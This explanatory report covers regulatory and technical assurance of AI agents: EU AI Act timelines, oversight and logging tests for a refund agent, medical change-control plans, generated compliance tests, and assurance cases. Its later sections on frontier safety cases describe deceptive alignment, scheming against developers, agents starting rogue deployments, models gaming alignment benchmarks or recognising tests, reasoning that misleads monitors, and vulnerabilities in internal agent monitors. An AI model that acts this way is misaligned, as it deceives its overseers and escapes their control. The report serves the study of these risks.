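The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or judging creditworthiness, and AI in products that other safety laws in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices. The main duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities were late. The dates are now:

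| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025, with two further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

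An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list ordinary customer service. That would change if the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, since this means judging their creditworthiness. The worked example below assumes that the shop does this, and that it both built and runs the agent. The Act would then treat the shop as both provider and deployer, with the duties of each.

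Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A shop that launched its agent in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged without meeting the high-risk duties. But few agents stay unchanged for long, and the article doesn't list which changes are significant, so the shop would have to decide whether switching to a new model counts. It very likely would, because the model affects every decision the agent makes.

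### Human oversight and record-keeping for the refund agent

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), override its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer to give this job to people with the right competence, training and authority.

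Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum of six months for keeping these logs, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. For the refund agent, the shop might turn these duties into the following tests:

| Legal text | Requirement | Test | Pass condition | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14: stop in a safe state | Staff can stop any run without leaving a payment in doubt | Press stop at a random moment in 300 runs, some with a payment pending | No new tool call after two seconds, and a known status for every payment | Time of the press, last call, payment status, who took over |
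| Article 14: override | Staff can reverse any decision | Have staff reverse 100 decisions | Every reversal takes effect, and the agent never undoes one | Both decisions, the staff member, the reason |
| Article 14: automation bias | Reviewers notice the agent's mistakes | Hide 40 wrong recommendations among 200 escalated cases | Reviewers catch at least 36 | Reviewers' answers and training |
| Article 12: automatic records | An outsider can reconstruct any decision | Give an auditor only the logs of 50 random runs, and ask what the agent knew and which policy applied | All 50 answers match what happened | The logs and the auditor's answers |
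| Articles 19 and 26: retention | Logs last at least six months and have no gaps | Retrieve six-month-old logs, and cut off the logging service during test runs | The old logs are complete, and the agent makes no payment it can't log | Results of both checks |

The Act sets none of these numbers. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting, so the shop has to justify its thresholds. By the earlier formula for clean records, 300 successful stops imply a failure rate below about 1% for stopping, but 50 correct reconstructions only imply a failure rate below about 6% for reconstructing events from the logs.

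The automation-bias test examines the shop's staff, so no benchmark score for the agent could replace it. It also needs more cases than the shop might expect, because even if reviewers catch 36 of 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from 77% to 96%. The Act requires only that reviewers can stay aware of automation bias, so testing their catch rate may set a stricter standard than a court would. Catch rate still seems the right thing to measure, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and approve everything anyway.

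The Act lists exact log fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 specifies only the purposes logs must serve, which are to help identify risks and substantial modifications and to support monitoring after release.

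The shop therefore has to choose which fields to log. The twelve that Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues proposed for runtime monitoring are a sensible start, and the shop should add the versions of the model, policy and tools. Six months may also be too short, because the evidence would be gone if a customer complained after seven. The shop thus has a reason to keep logs for as long as customers can bring claims. But data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal details, so the shop could delete names and addresses early and keep the order number, the amounts and the reason for the decision.

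### Standards and official guidance

A company would normally look to a technical standard for thresholds like these. In the EU, companies can choose whether to follow a harmonised standard, but if they build a system to one, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest. Companies therefore cannot yet get that presumption for their logs or human oversight.

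Official guidance carries less legal weight. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after release, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act let the Commission impose a template, but the July amendment removed that power to give providers more flexibility. The same amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies, which outside assessment bodies use when they apply for official designation, but the list contains no tests for agents.

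For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance. The code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that the results also hold outside the test. The model supplier is responsible for these evaluations, and a shop that rents the model can't use them as evidence about its own scaffold, tools and policy.

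The newest federal testing scheme in the United States is voluntary and covers only models' hacking abilities. President Trump ordered it on 2 June in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that agencies had until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring these abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

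The White House finished the framework on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests are meant to measure offensive abilities before a model's wider release. A White House official didn't immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

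Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government tests a model on its own or an agent with tools, or how many attempts it allows. Earlier sections showed how much both can affect a result. The scheme places no duty on a shop that uses an agent.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, offers more practical advice in its draft guide NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of government institutes that ran the joint testing exercise, built on this draft in *Best Practice*, its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators.

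The network's guide advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to read test items by hand where they can. They should check that a benchmark is hard enough to show differences between the models, has enough items, and is unlikely to have leaked into training data. If software grades the answers, they should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. They should record every change they make to prompts or scoring.

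The guide notes that much of this advice also applies to agents, but it does not cover tests of agents, red-teaming or tests of how a model is inclined to behave. For agent reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a protocol from METR, Rabanser and colleagues' reliability measures, and Zhu and colleagues' benchmark checklist. Testers who want official advice on agents are therefore sent partly to research papers covered in earlier sections.

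The guide suggests that evaluators may adjust the prompts between runs, for example to reduce refusals, when they want to find the most a model can do. In a compliance test, the shop should leave those prompts alone because it needs to know how the agent behaves in the configuration that customers use.

### How medical regulators approve changes in advance

Makers of medical software have long faced the problem that Article 111(2) creates for agents, which is how to improve a product without starting its approval again. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan has three parts:

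- The description of modifications sets out which changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass conditions.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

The manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new submission.

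Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans (the numbers here are invented). Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanner models. Before each release, the company must test the software on 1,000 scans not used in training, 200 of which show a stroke. The lower end of the 95% interval for the share of strokes found must be at least 85%, and false alarms must not rise. A version that finds 184 of the 200 strokes (92%) meets the first condition, because the interval is 87% to 95%. A version that finds 176 (88%) fails, because its interval starts at 83%. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it needs a new submission.

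These rules differ in legal force. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on change plans is final, while its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft. In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation imposes binding duties after release, but the official guidance on how those duties fit with the AI Act is not binding.

The EU's post-market duties address problems that arise without the maker changing the device, which a change plan doesn't cover. The stroke software, for example, could get worse because a hospital starts treating much older patients. The regulation requires makers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life and to update their assessment of its risks. They must report serious incidents and statistically significant increases in certain less serious ones. This works like the regular sampling recommended earlier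 for drift, except that the law requires it.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act similarly allows advance approval of some changes. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. For medical devices, the amendment also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already gives at least equal protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

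A change plan would suit most of an agent's parts. A medical agent's maker could describe a new guideline, an extra data source or a revised prompt in advance, with a test for each. The underlying model is harder to cover, because the FDA expects a plan to describe specific changes that the maker can verify, and a switch to whichever model the supplier releases next isn't specific. The maker could limit the plan to new versions from one supplier, keep the agent's tools and permissions the same, run a full set of tests before release and have a way to restore the old version. The maker would also need a guarantee that the supplier won't change the model unannounced.

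The shop could borrow the method even though no regulator asks for it. It might approve in advance any return window between 14 and 60 days, as long as the agent passes a fixed set of refund requests, with the expected answers updated to match the new window. Adding a payment tool would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

### AgenticEval and tests generated from regulations

Writing tests for each duty by hand is slow, and laws change. COMPL-AI, an earlier project, translated the EU AI Act into a set of benchmarks in 2024. In September 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenticEval*, tried to automate the work with four cooperating agents:

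1. A specialist agent splits a regulation into a tree of single rules. It searches the web for real cases and uses them to describe what following and breaking each rule would look like.
2. A generator agent writes a group of questions for each rule. One is open-ended, and others turn it into a trick, a multiple-choice or true-or-false question, or a question about an image.
3. An evaluator agent puts the questions to the model under test and judges each answer against a written criterion.
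4. An analyst agent studies the passes and failures and suggests a new line of attack. The generator then writes harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Wang and colleagues tested 11 models against three sets of rules. On the EU AI Act, GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to 72.50% of the questions at first and 36.36% after repeated rounds. In the main comparison, GPT-5 averaged 67% on the Act, 79% on NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and 68% on the principles of Singapore's financial regulator. Grok 4 averaged 36% on the Act. These models are now out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

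GPT-5's "compliance" figure fell between the first round and the last because the questions got harder, not because the model became less lawful. A tester who stopped at a different round would have published a different figure for the same model and law. The fall is evidence that a fixed list of questions can miss weaknesses, much as a static list of prompt injections can miss ones that adaptive attacks find.

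The tests also cover only a small part of the law. The eight categories in the EU results appear to match the eight practices that Article 5 originally banned, such as social scoring and building face databases from scraped images. None of them covers logging or human oversight. On 2 December 2026, two more bans took effect, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that make child sexual abuse material. A test suite from 2025 wouldn't reflect these additions, though AgenticEval could in principle produce new questions from the amended text.

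GPT-4.1 powered the specialist, the evaluator and the analyst, so if it misread a rule at the start, the same misreading could affect both the questions and the grades. Another limitation is that AgenticEval grades answers, while a refund agent would break the law mostly through the tool calls it makes or fails to make. ShieldAgent, another 2025 system that Wang and colleagues discuss, comes closer to covering this because it checks an agent's sequence of actions against rules drawn from a policy. Agent-C and ContrAgent, from the section on temporal rules, do this with formal logic, though their rules came from company procedures rather than legislation.

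### From a compliance score to compliance with the law

Mirto and colleagues observe that regulators state what they expect, but the engineering methods for demonstrating it remain scattered across separate fields. There is a good case for generating tests by machine, because a machine can quickly turn hundreds of rules into rough tests and repeat the work when the law or the model changes. The tests are valuable for the failures they find. If the refund agent tells 20 of 300 test customers that it is human, the shop has found a probable breach and can fix it before a real customer complains.

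A high score is much weaker evidence than a failure. An average can hide the complete neglect of one duty. Suppose the shop runs 20 tests on each of five duties, and the agent passes them all except the 20 on stopping safely. It scores 80%, even though the shop's staff can't stop it safely. Reporting each duty separately solves this problem, but not for duties that fall on the company. The shop must keep logs, train its reviewers and report serious incidents, and the agent's answers can't show that it has done so.

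Many legal standards also depend on facts outside the test. The new ban on intimate images applies to any system intended to make them. If a system has another purpose, its provider breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A model that produces one such image after 10,000 attacks may therefore be lawful, while an app sold to make them is unlawful even if it refuses every request in the test.

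Automatic scoring can also distort which duties get tested. The International Network warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards things a machine can easily score. For example, a program can check whether a stop button works, but not whether a junior employee would dare to press it while the manager is watching the sales figures.

I expect a lawyer to learn more from a table like the one for the refund agent than from any overall percentage, because the table shows where the shop had to interpret the law.

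The test depends on an interpretation of the legal duty, which a lawyer can dispute, while an engineer can dispute the test itself. A failed test also doesn't prove that the law was broken. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act doesn't require a notice that the customer is dealing with AI where this is obvious, so a shop's agent named RefundBot could fail a test by omitting the notice and might still be within the law.

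## Assurance cases and independent assessment

A table of duties and tests shows what the shop checked, but not why a passed test should persuade anyone that the agent is safe. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that other people can attack it. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. It has five parts:

- The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false.
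- The context fixes what the words in the claim mean and which version of the system it covers.
- The evidence consists of test results, proofs, logs and similar records.
- The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim.
- A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. It may cast doubt on a piece of evidence, on the step from evidence to claim, or on the claim itself.

### A small case for the refund agent

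Suppose the shop claims that its refund agent never pays an unverified customer. The context is the agent as it runs today, with its current model, scaffold, tools and policy. The shop defines a verified customer as someone who owns the account and has proved it in the last 600 seconds. If confirmation by the identity tool were enough, an impostor who fooled the tool would count as verified.

The argument is that the claim could fail in only four ways, and that the shop has an answer to each:

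| How the claim could fail | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| The gate in front of the payment tool allows a refund without a recent check | Formal rule: a proof that the gate allows a refund only if the identity tool confirmed the same customer in the last 600 seconds |
| Money goes out without passing the gate | Monitor log: all 10,000 refunds in last month's log followed a recent check |
| The identity tool confirms an impostor | Test result: the tool confirmed none of the impostors in 300 test runs |
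| Something has changed since the shop gathered this evidence | Revalidation condition: the case lapses after any change to the model, tools or policy until the shop has repeated the affected checks |

A reviewer first challenges the second row. The log records only the refunds that reach the gate, so it can't show whether money also goes out some other way. The shop compares the log with its bank's records and finds 10,012 refunds. The 12 missing from the log came from a small program that resends a refund when the payment service times out, sometimes hours after the identity check. The row's claim had therefore been false all month, even though the log was accurate. To repair the case, the shop sends the program's payments through the gate, removes every other way to pay, and compares the log with the bank's records daily.

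The reviewer's other defeater is that the impostors were all guessing at the customer's details, while a real thief may have bought the right name, email address and postcode from a data leak. The shop runs 60 more tests with impostors who know all three, and the identity tool confirms every one because it checks nothing else. Rewriting the argument can't fix this, so the shop changes the agent by adding a code sent to the customer's phone. It then runs 300 new tests with well-informed impostors who don't have the phone. The tool confirms none of them, which puts the rate below about 1% for impostors of this kind.

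A thief who has also stolen the customer's phone would still get the money. The shop keeps this as an open defeater and narrows its claim to what the evidence supports. It now claims that the agent pays only people the identity tool has confirmed in the last 600 seconds, and that the tool confirms fewer than 1% of impostors who lack the customer's phone.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgment, and the potential damage. For the stolen phone, the shop might write that a code proves only that someone has the phone, not who they are, that few thieves have both the phone and the details, and that each theft costs at most 100 dollars because larger refunds go to a person. If phone theft becomes common, the shop can see which assumption has failed and reopen the defeater.

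### From hazard to claim

An assurance case is easier to maintain if the shop can trace each claim back to the danger that prompted it. For a customer who walks away from a shared computer, the chain might be:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Someone else sits down at the computer and asks for a refund |
| Requirement | A refund needs an identity check at most 600 seconds old |
| Scenario | A simulated customer verifies, waits, and then asks for the money |
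| Trajectory | Check at 0 seconds, refund request at 700 seconds |
| Monitor | The check is 700 seconds old, which breaks the rule |
| Decision | The gate blocks the refund, and the agent asks for a new check |
| Claim | The agent never pays on a check older than 600 seconds |

Suppose the shop decides that 600 seconds is too long and changes the requirement to 300. The hazard is the same, but the shop has to review everything below the requirement. The old scenario still produces a violation, but it no longer tests the limit closely, so the tester adds one in which a customer waits 400 seconds. The shop also has to update the limit in the monitor and repeat the proof about the gate.

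The shop can reuse some of its old trajectories because they have timestamps. A program can mark last month's refunds that relied on a check between 300 and 600 seconds old, which were acceptable then but would be violations now. But these records can't show what the agent would have done if the gate had blocked it. The agent might have asked for a new check, or told the customer that the refund had gone through. The shop can't make the new claim about the whole agent until it has new runs that show what the agent does when blocked.

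The chain can also be followed in the other direction. When the shop found 12 refunds that had bypassed the gate, it had no scenario or requirement for them because nobody had listed the resending program as a hazard. Mirto and colleagues include "audit-ready evidence structures" in their research agenda. With records linked in this way, an auditor could start from a single payment and work back to the reason for the rule that allowed it.

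### Safety cases for frontier models

Assurance cases are harder to make for the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observes that safety cases now feature prominently in leading developers' safety policies and in international research agendas. The paper uses methods from established safety engineering to work through its own safety case, drawing on theoretical "sketches" by AI alignment researchers. The case covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

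*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents another worked case, for agents at a company called RobotCorp. The case builds on an earlier one from Google DeepMind that relied on inability, the argument that a model can't do serious harm because it lacks a necessary skill, such as stealth. The new case relies mainly on control, the argument that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to do such harm.

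A table in the paper lists the defeaters by the part of the case they attack. One claim in the case is that agents under oversight can't cause harm unless they are as stealthy as the best humans. The defeater is that an agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, and so not need stealth. It is rated "High" in the table and marked as acknowledged but unresolved. The paper adds that an open defeater doesn't mean the case will fail, and that there are good grounds for dropping the inability branch.

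This defeater is less serious for the refund agent, whose gate holds each payment until the check is complete.

Apollo Research has proposed claims for a case about a model that might work against its own developers. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to say with confidence that:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
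2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Someone would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Testing the finished model provides evidence mostly about the second claim. The first and third concern the model's history, so an assessor needs training records and internal logs. The "never" in the third claim covers every run, and a developer's search for subversion could miss a case, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins did. The fourth claim is open to doubt because a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did with the Mythos 5 transcript.

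Of the documents in regular use, developers' risk reports come closest to a safety case. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of such reports from Anthropic, dated October 2025 and March, May, October and November 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a rogue deployment, meaning copies of an agent running without the company's permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

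METR expected this conclusion to go out of date quickly because it thought rogue deployments could become much more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing each model at its public release. That seems right for agents that a company uses internally, since they can do damage before any release. But a periodic assessment can still become outdated before the next one begins, so it needs revalidation conditions like the shop's.

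### Criticisms of the method

The people who write a safety case usually want to reach its claim, so confirmation bias may lead them to look harder for support than for problems. A list of defeaters is meant to counter this bias, but the writers can fill it with weak objections. The shop could have recorded that customers sometimes misspell their names, shown that this does no harm, and never mentioned the resending program. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and superficial arguments, and asks for a written justification whenever someone dismisses a defeater. Reviewers can use the justification to check the dismissal, but not to find objections that nobody thought of. At least some of the defeaters should therefore come from people with no stake in the result.

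Numbers can make a weak case look rigorous. Suppose the shop's managers feel 95% sure of each of the four rows in their case. If they treat the rows as independent and multiply the figures, they get $0.95^4$, or 81%. If they feel 99% sure of each, they get 96%. The agent is the same either way, and the managers could choose whichever starting figure gives the answer they need. It's better to give numbers for things the shop has counted, such as 300 runs without a failure, and to describe the rest of the judgment in words.

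Evidence can also be sound but support a different claim, as the gate's log did. This problem is harder to fix for frontier models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's evidence into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and discusses where each falls short. For fixed tests, it considers whether results carry over to real use and whether models recognise that they are being tested.

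Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside groups could usefully check safety cases and company commitments, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to game them.

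A safety case can make such gaps visible, as the RobotCorp table does with its unresolved defeater, and this is useful to readers who treat the case as a list of what remains unknown. It is not enough when a company or regulator needs a yes-or-no decision, because an assessor then has to approve or reject an argument without an agreed standard for its evidence. Cotra proposes making the evidence public, since nobody can develop standards from private judgments.

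### What an assessor can see

Suppose the shop hires an outside assessor to check its original claim. If she can only chat with the agent, she can discover that a thief with leaked details gets through, but not the resending program, which never appears in a conversation. The gate's log wouldn't reveal that program either, so she needs the bank's records to find it.

Her independence matters too, because a problem that she finds but plays down is as invisible to the public as one she misses. Suppose 30% of agents like this one have a serious fault, an assessor gives a clean report to 95% of sound agents, and she also gives one to a share $m$ of faulty agents. After a clean report, the chance that the agent is faulty is

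$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{0.3\,m}{0.3\,m + 0.7 \times 0.95}$$

In an invented example, an agent has a 30% chance of having a fault before it is assessed. If an independent assessor with full access misses 20% of faults, a clean report from her lowers that chance to about 8%. If she can use only the chat window and misses 80%, a clean report lowers it only to about 27%. If she has full access but plays down half of the faults she finds, she gives a clean report to 60% of faulty agents, and the chance of a fault after a clean report is about 21%. A lack of independence can therefore undo most of the benefit of good access.

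Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites three objections to this: some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and models can recognise tests. It argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with the same access as its employees. Apollo has been taking steps to become one, so it has an interest in the matter, but that doesn't weaken its argument from the Hugging Face attack.

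METR's work in 2026 gives some idea of what assessors can achieve with access. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability is a defeater for any claim that the company would notice an agent's misbehaviour, and the assessors could not have found them by questioning a chatbot.

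### METR's terms in autumn 2026

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after the company's feedback but kept all their conclusions. They describe the review as fairly lightweight and expect different terms in future.

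METR described its approach to risk assessment in October 2026 and applied it at Anthropic in work published on 5 November. It assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's research and reviewed the company's account of that risk in its August report. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

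METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

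Readers of the first review could be fairly sure that nothing was missing from it, but the reviewers had seen little. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see, which is the situation Cotra objects to. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make such access produce useful results. Publishing what kinds of evidence a company withheld, as METR did, is a partial answer because it shows readers which conclusions they can't check.

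The extra access did lead to a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but says the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the top-level claim would have missed this disagreement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, among them METR, Apollo Research and the research company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily. But he argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

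### Doubts about the evaluators

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September report for the US broadcaster NPR (Huo, 2026), found many questions about the state of the science of AI evaluation and the independence of the field. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) adds that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

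Doubts about evaluators' independence concern money and careers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that directs donations to causes including AI safety. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. He argues that many of the members grew with effective altruist money and share people with each other and with the industry. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce, another evaluator, and the head of Guidelight, a third evaluator, was once a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

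METR responds to such concerns with a conflict-of-interest policy and a promise to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It relies on donations, and reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, but METR doesn't list these companies as a source of funds.

Shared careers and donors make evaluators more likely to share blind spots, such as a strong interest in catastrophe and less in whether an agent cheats customers. A second opinion from the same circle is therefore worth less than one from outside it. These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR has published criticism of the companies it works with. Dependence on access seems the more serious problem, and donations can't fix it. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can decline to invite them back, and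 everyone involved knows this.

### Calls for mandatory testing

In December 2026, Microsoft called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes three layers: rigorous testing by the developer, assessment by qualified outsiders, and government testing for the most serious risks, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Governments would build on the industry's existing practices but keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions. Microsoft also wants countries to accept each other's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent.

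Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made a similar call in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

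David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out smaller rivals who can't afford the tests. Microsoft's proposal is open to the same suspicion, since it asks governments to involve the industry from the start. Limiting the duty to the strongest models partly answers the objection, because most start-ups would never face it, but it would still be an obstacle for a newcomer who caught up.

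Cotra's point about the immature science is harder to answer. Compulsory testing would give assessors access that a company couldn't withdraw, but not a way to measure a model's hidden aims. A mandatory pass mark could do harm if it made an unreliable test legally binding. The immature science is a good reason to be cautious about pass marks, but a much weaker reason not to make companies hand over evidence. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

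Under any of these proposals, the shop would still have to test its own gate, identity tool and resending program. Microsoft separately advises people who run agents to give each agent an identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions its task needs, to enforce those limits with controls outside the model, and to keep records that others can verify. An outside assessor would need the same records to find the 12 missing refunds.

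## What the literature covers and where it is thin

There is plenty of research on whether an agent can do its job, but much less on how long a good test result stays valid. Mirto and colleagues measured this imbalance in a mapping study, which sorts and counts papers without combining their results or judging their quality.

### Sorting 262 papers

Mirto and colleagues searched five databases for papers that first appeared between January 2019 and March 2026. After removing duplicates and papers outside those dates, they had 4,767 records. One reviewer selected 506 of these by title and abstract and added 49 found through citations, blogs and conversations. The reviewer then read all 555 in full and kept 262.

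Every paper had to be about checking software that acts over several steps, but the software didn't have to use a language model, so the collection includes work on drones and other autonomous machines. The collection is very recent, with 209 of the papers dating from 2025 or the first three months of 2026.

The reviewer assigned each paper one primary concern. This was behaviour for 105 papers, safety for 61, interaction among agents for 47, regulation for 35 and time for 14. Of the 61 safety papers, 29 deal with attacks, 23 with faults and accidents, and 9 with both.

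The temporal category covers only whether evidence stays valid after a model, tool or policy changes. A paper on enforcing rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as requiring an identity check before a refund, would usually count as safety work, so the figure of 14 doesn't show that researchers neglect such rules. In their review of specification and enforcement, Dantas and colleagues found that 13 of 38 studies used temporal logic, more than used any other formal method.

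### What kind of evidence the papers offer

The reviewer also recorded the kinds of evidence that each paper contributes. A paper can appear in several rows of this table:

| Kind of evidence | Behaviour | Safety | Multi-agent | Regulatory | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 97 | 38 | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| Runtime monitor | 8 | 32 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Test with a physical process, real or simulated | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
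| Assurance case | 0 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Detecting drift and managing updates | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Analysis of regulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| None of these | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| All papers | 105 | 61 | 47 | 35 | 14 |

Benchmarks appear in 97 of the 105 behavioural papers and 36 of the 47 multi-agent papers. Some, such as MultiAgentBench, score how well agents work together. No multi-agent paper contributes an assurance case, which is a worked argument that a system is safe.

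The papers also cover a narrow range of settings. In 190 of the 262 papers, no human takes part in the system's work. Only 33 have a person in the loop and eight have a person supervising. In the other 31, the human role is unclear or the question doesn't apply. Simulated environments appear in 175 papers and real ones in 54. In 209 papers, the system doesn't adapt during the study, and only 40 papers involve memory that lasts beyond a session. No second reader checked these labels, but the differences between the counts are large. A refund agent that passes cases to staff and keeps notes for months differs from most of the systems in these papers.

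### How far the counts support talk of gaps

Researchers can publish many papers on a problem without solving it. Mirto and colleagues did not assess the quality of the papers, and many widely used benchmarks have turned out to have serious flaws. If a shop's grader passes an agent that skips the identity check, more benchmarks with similar graders would not catch the mistake.

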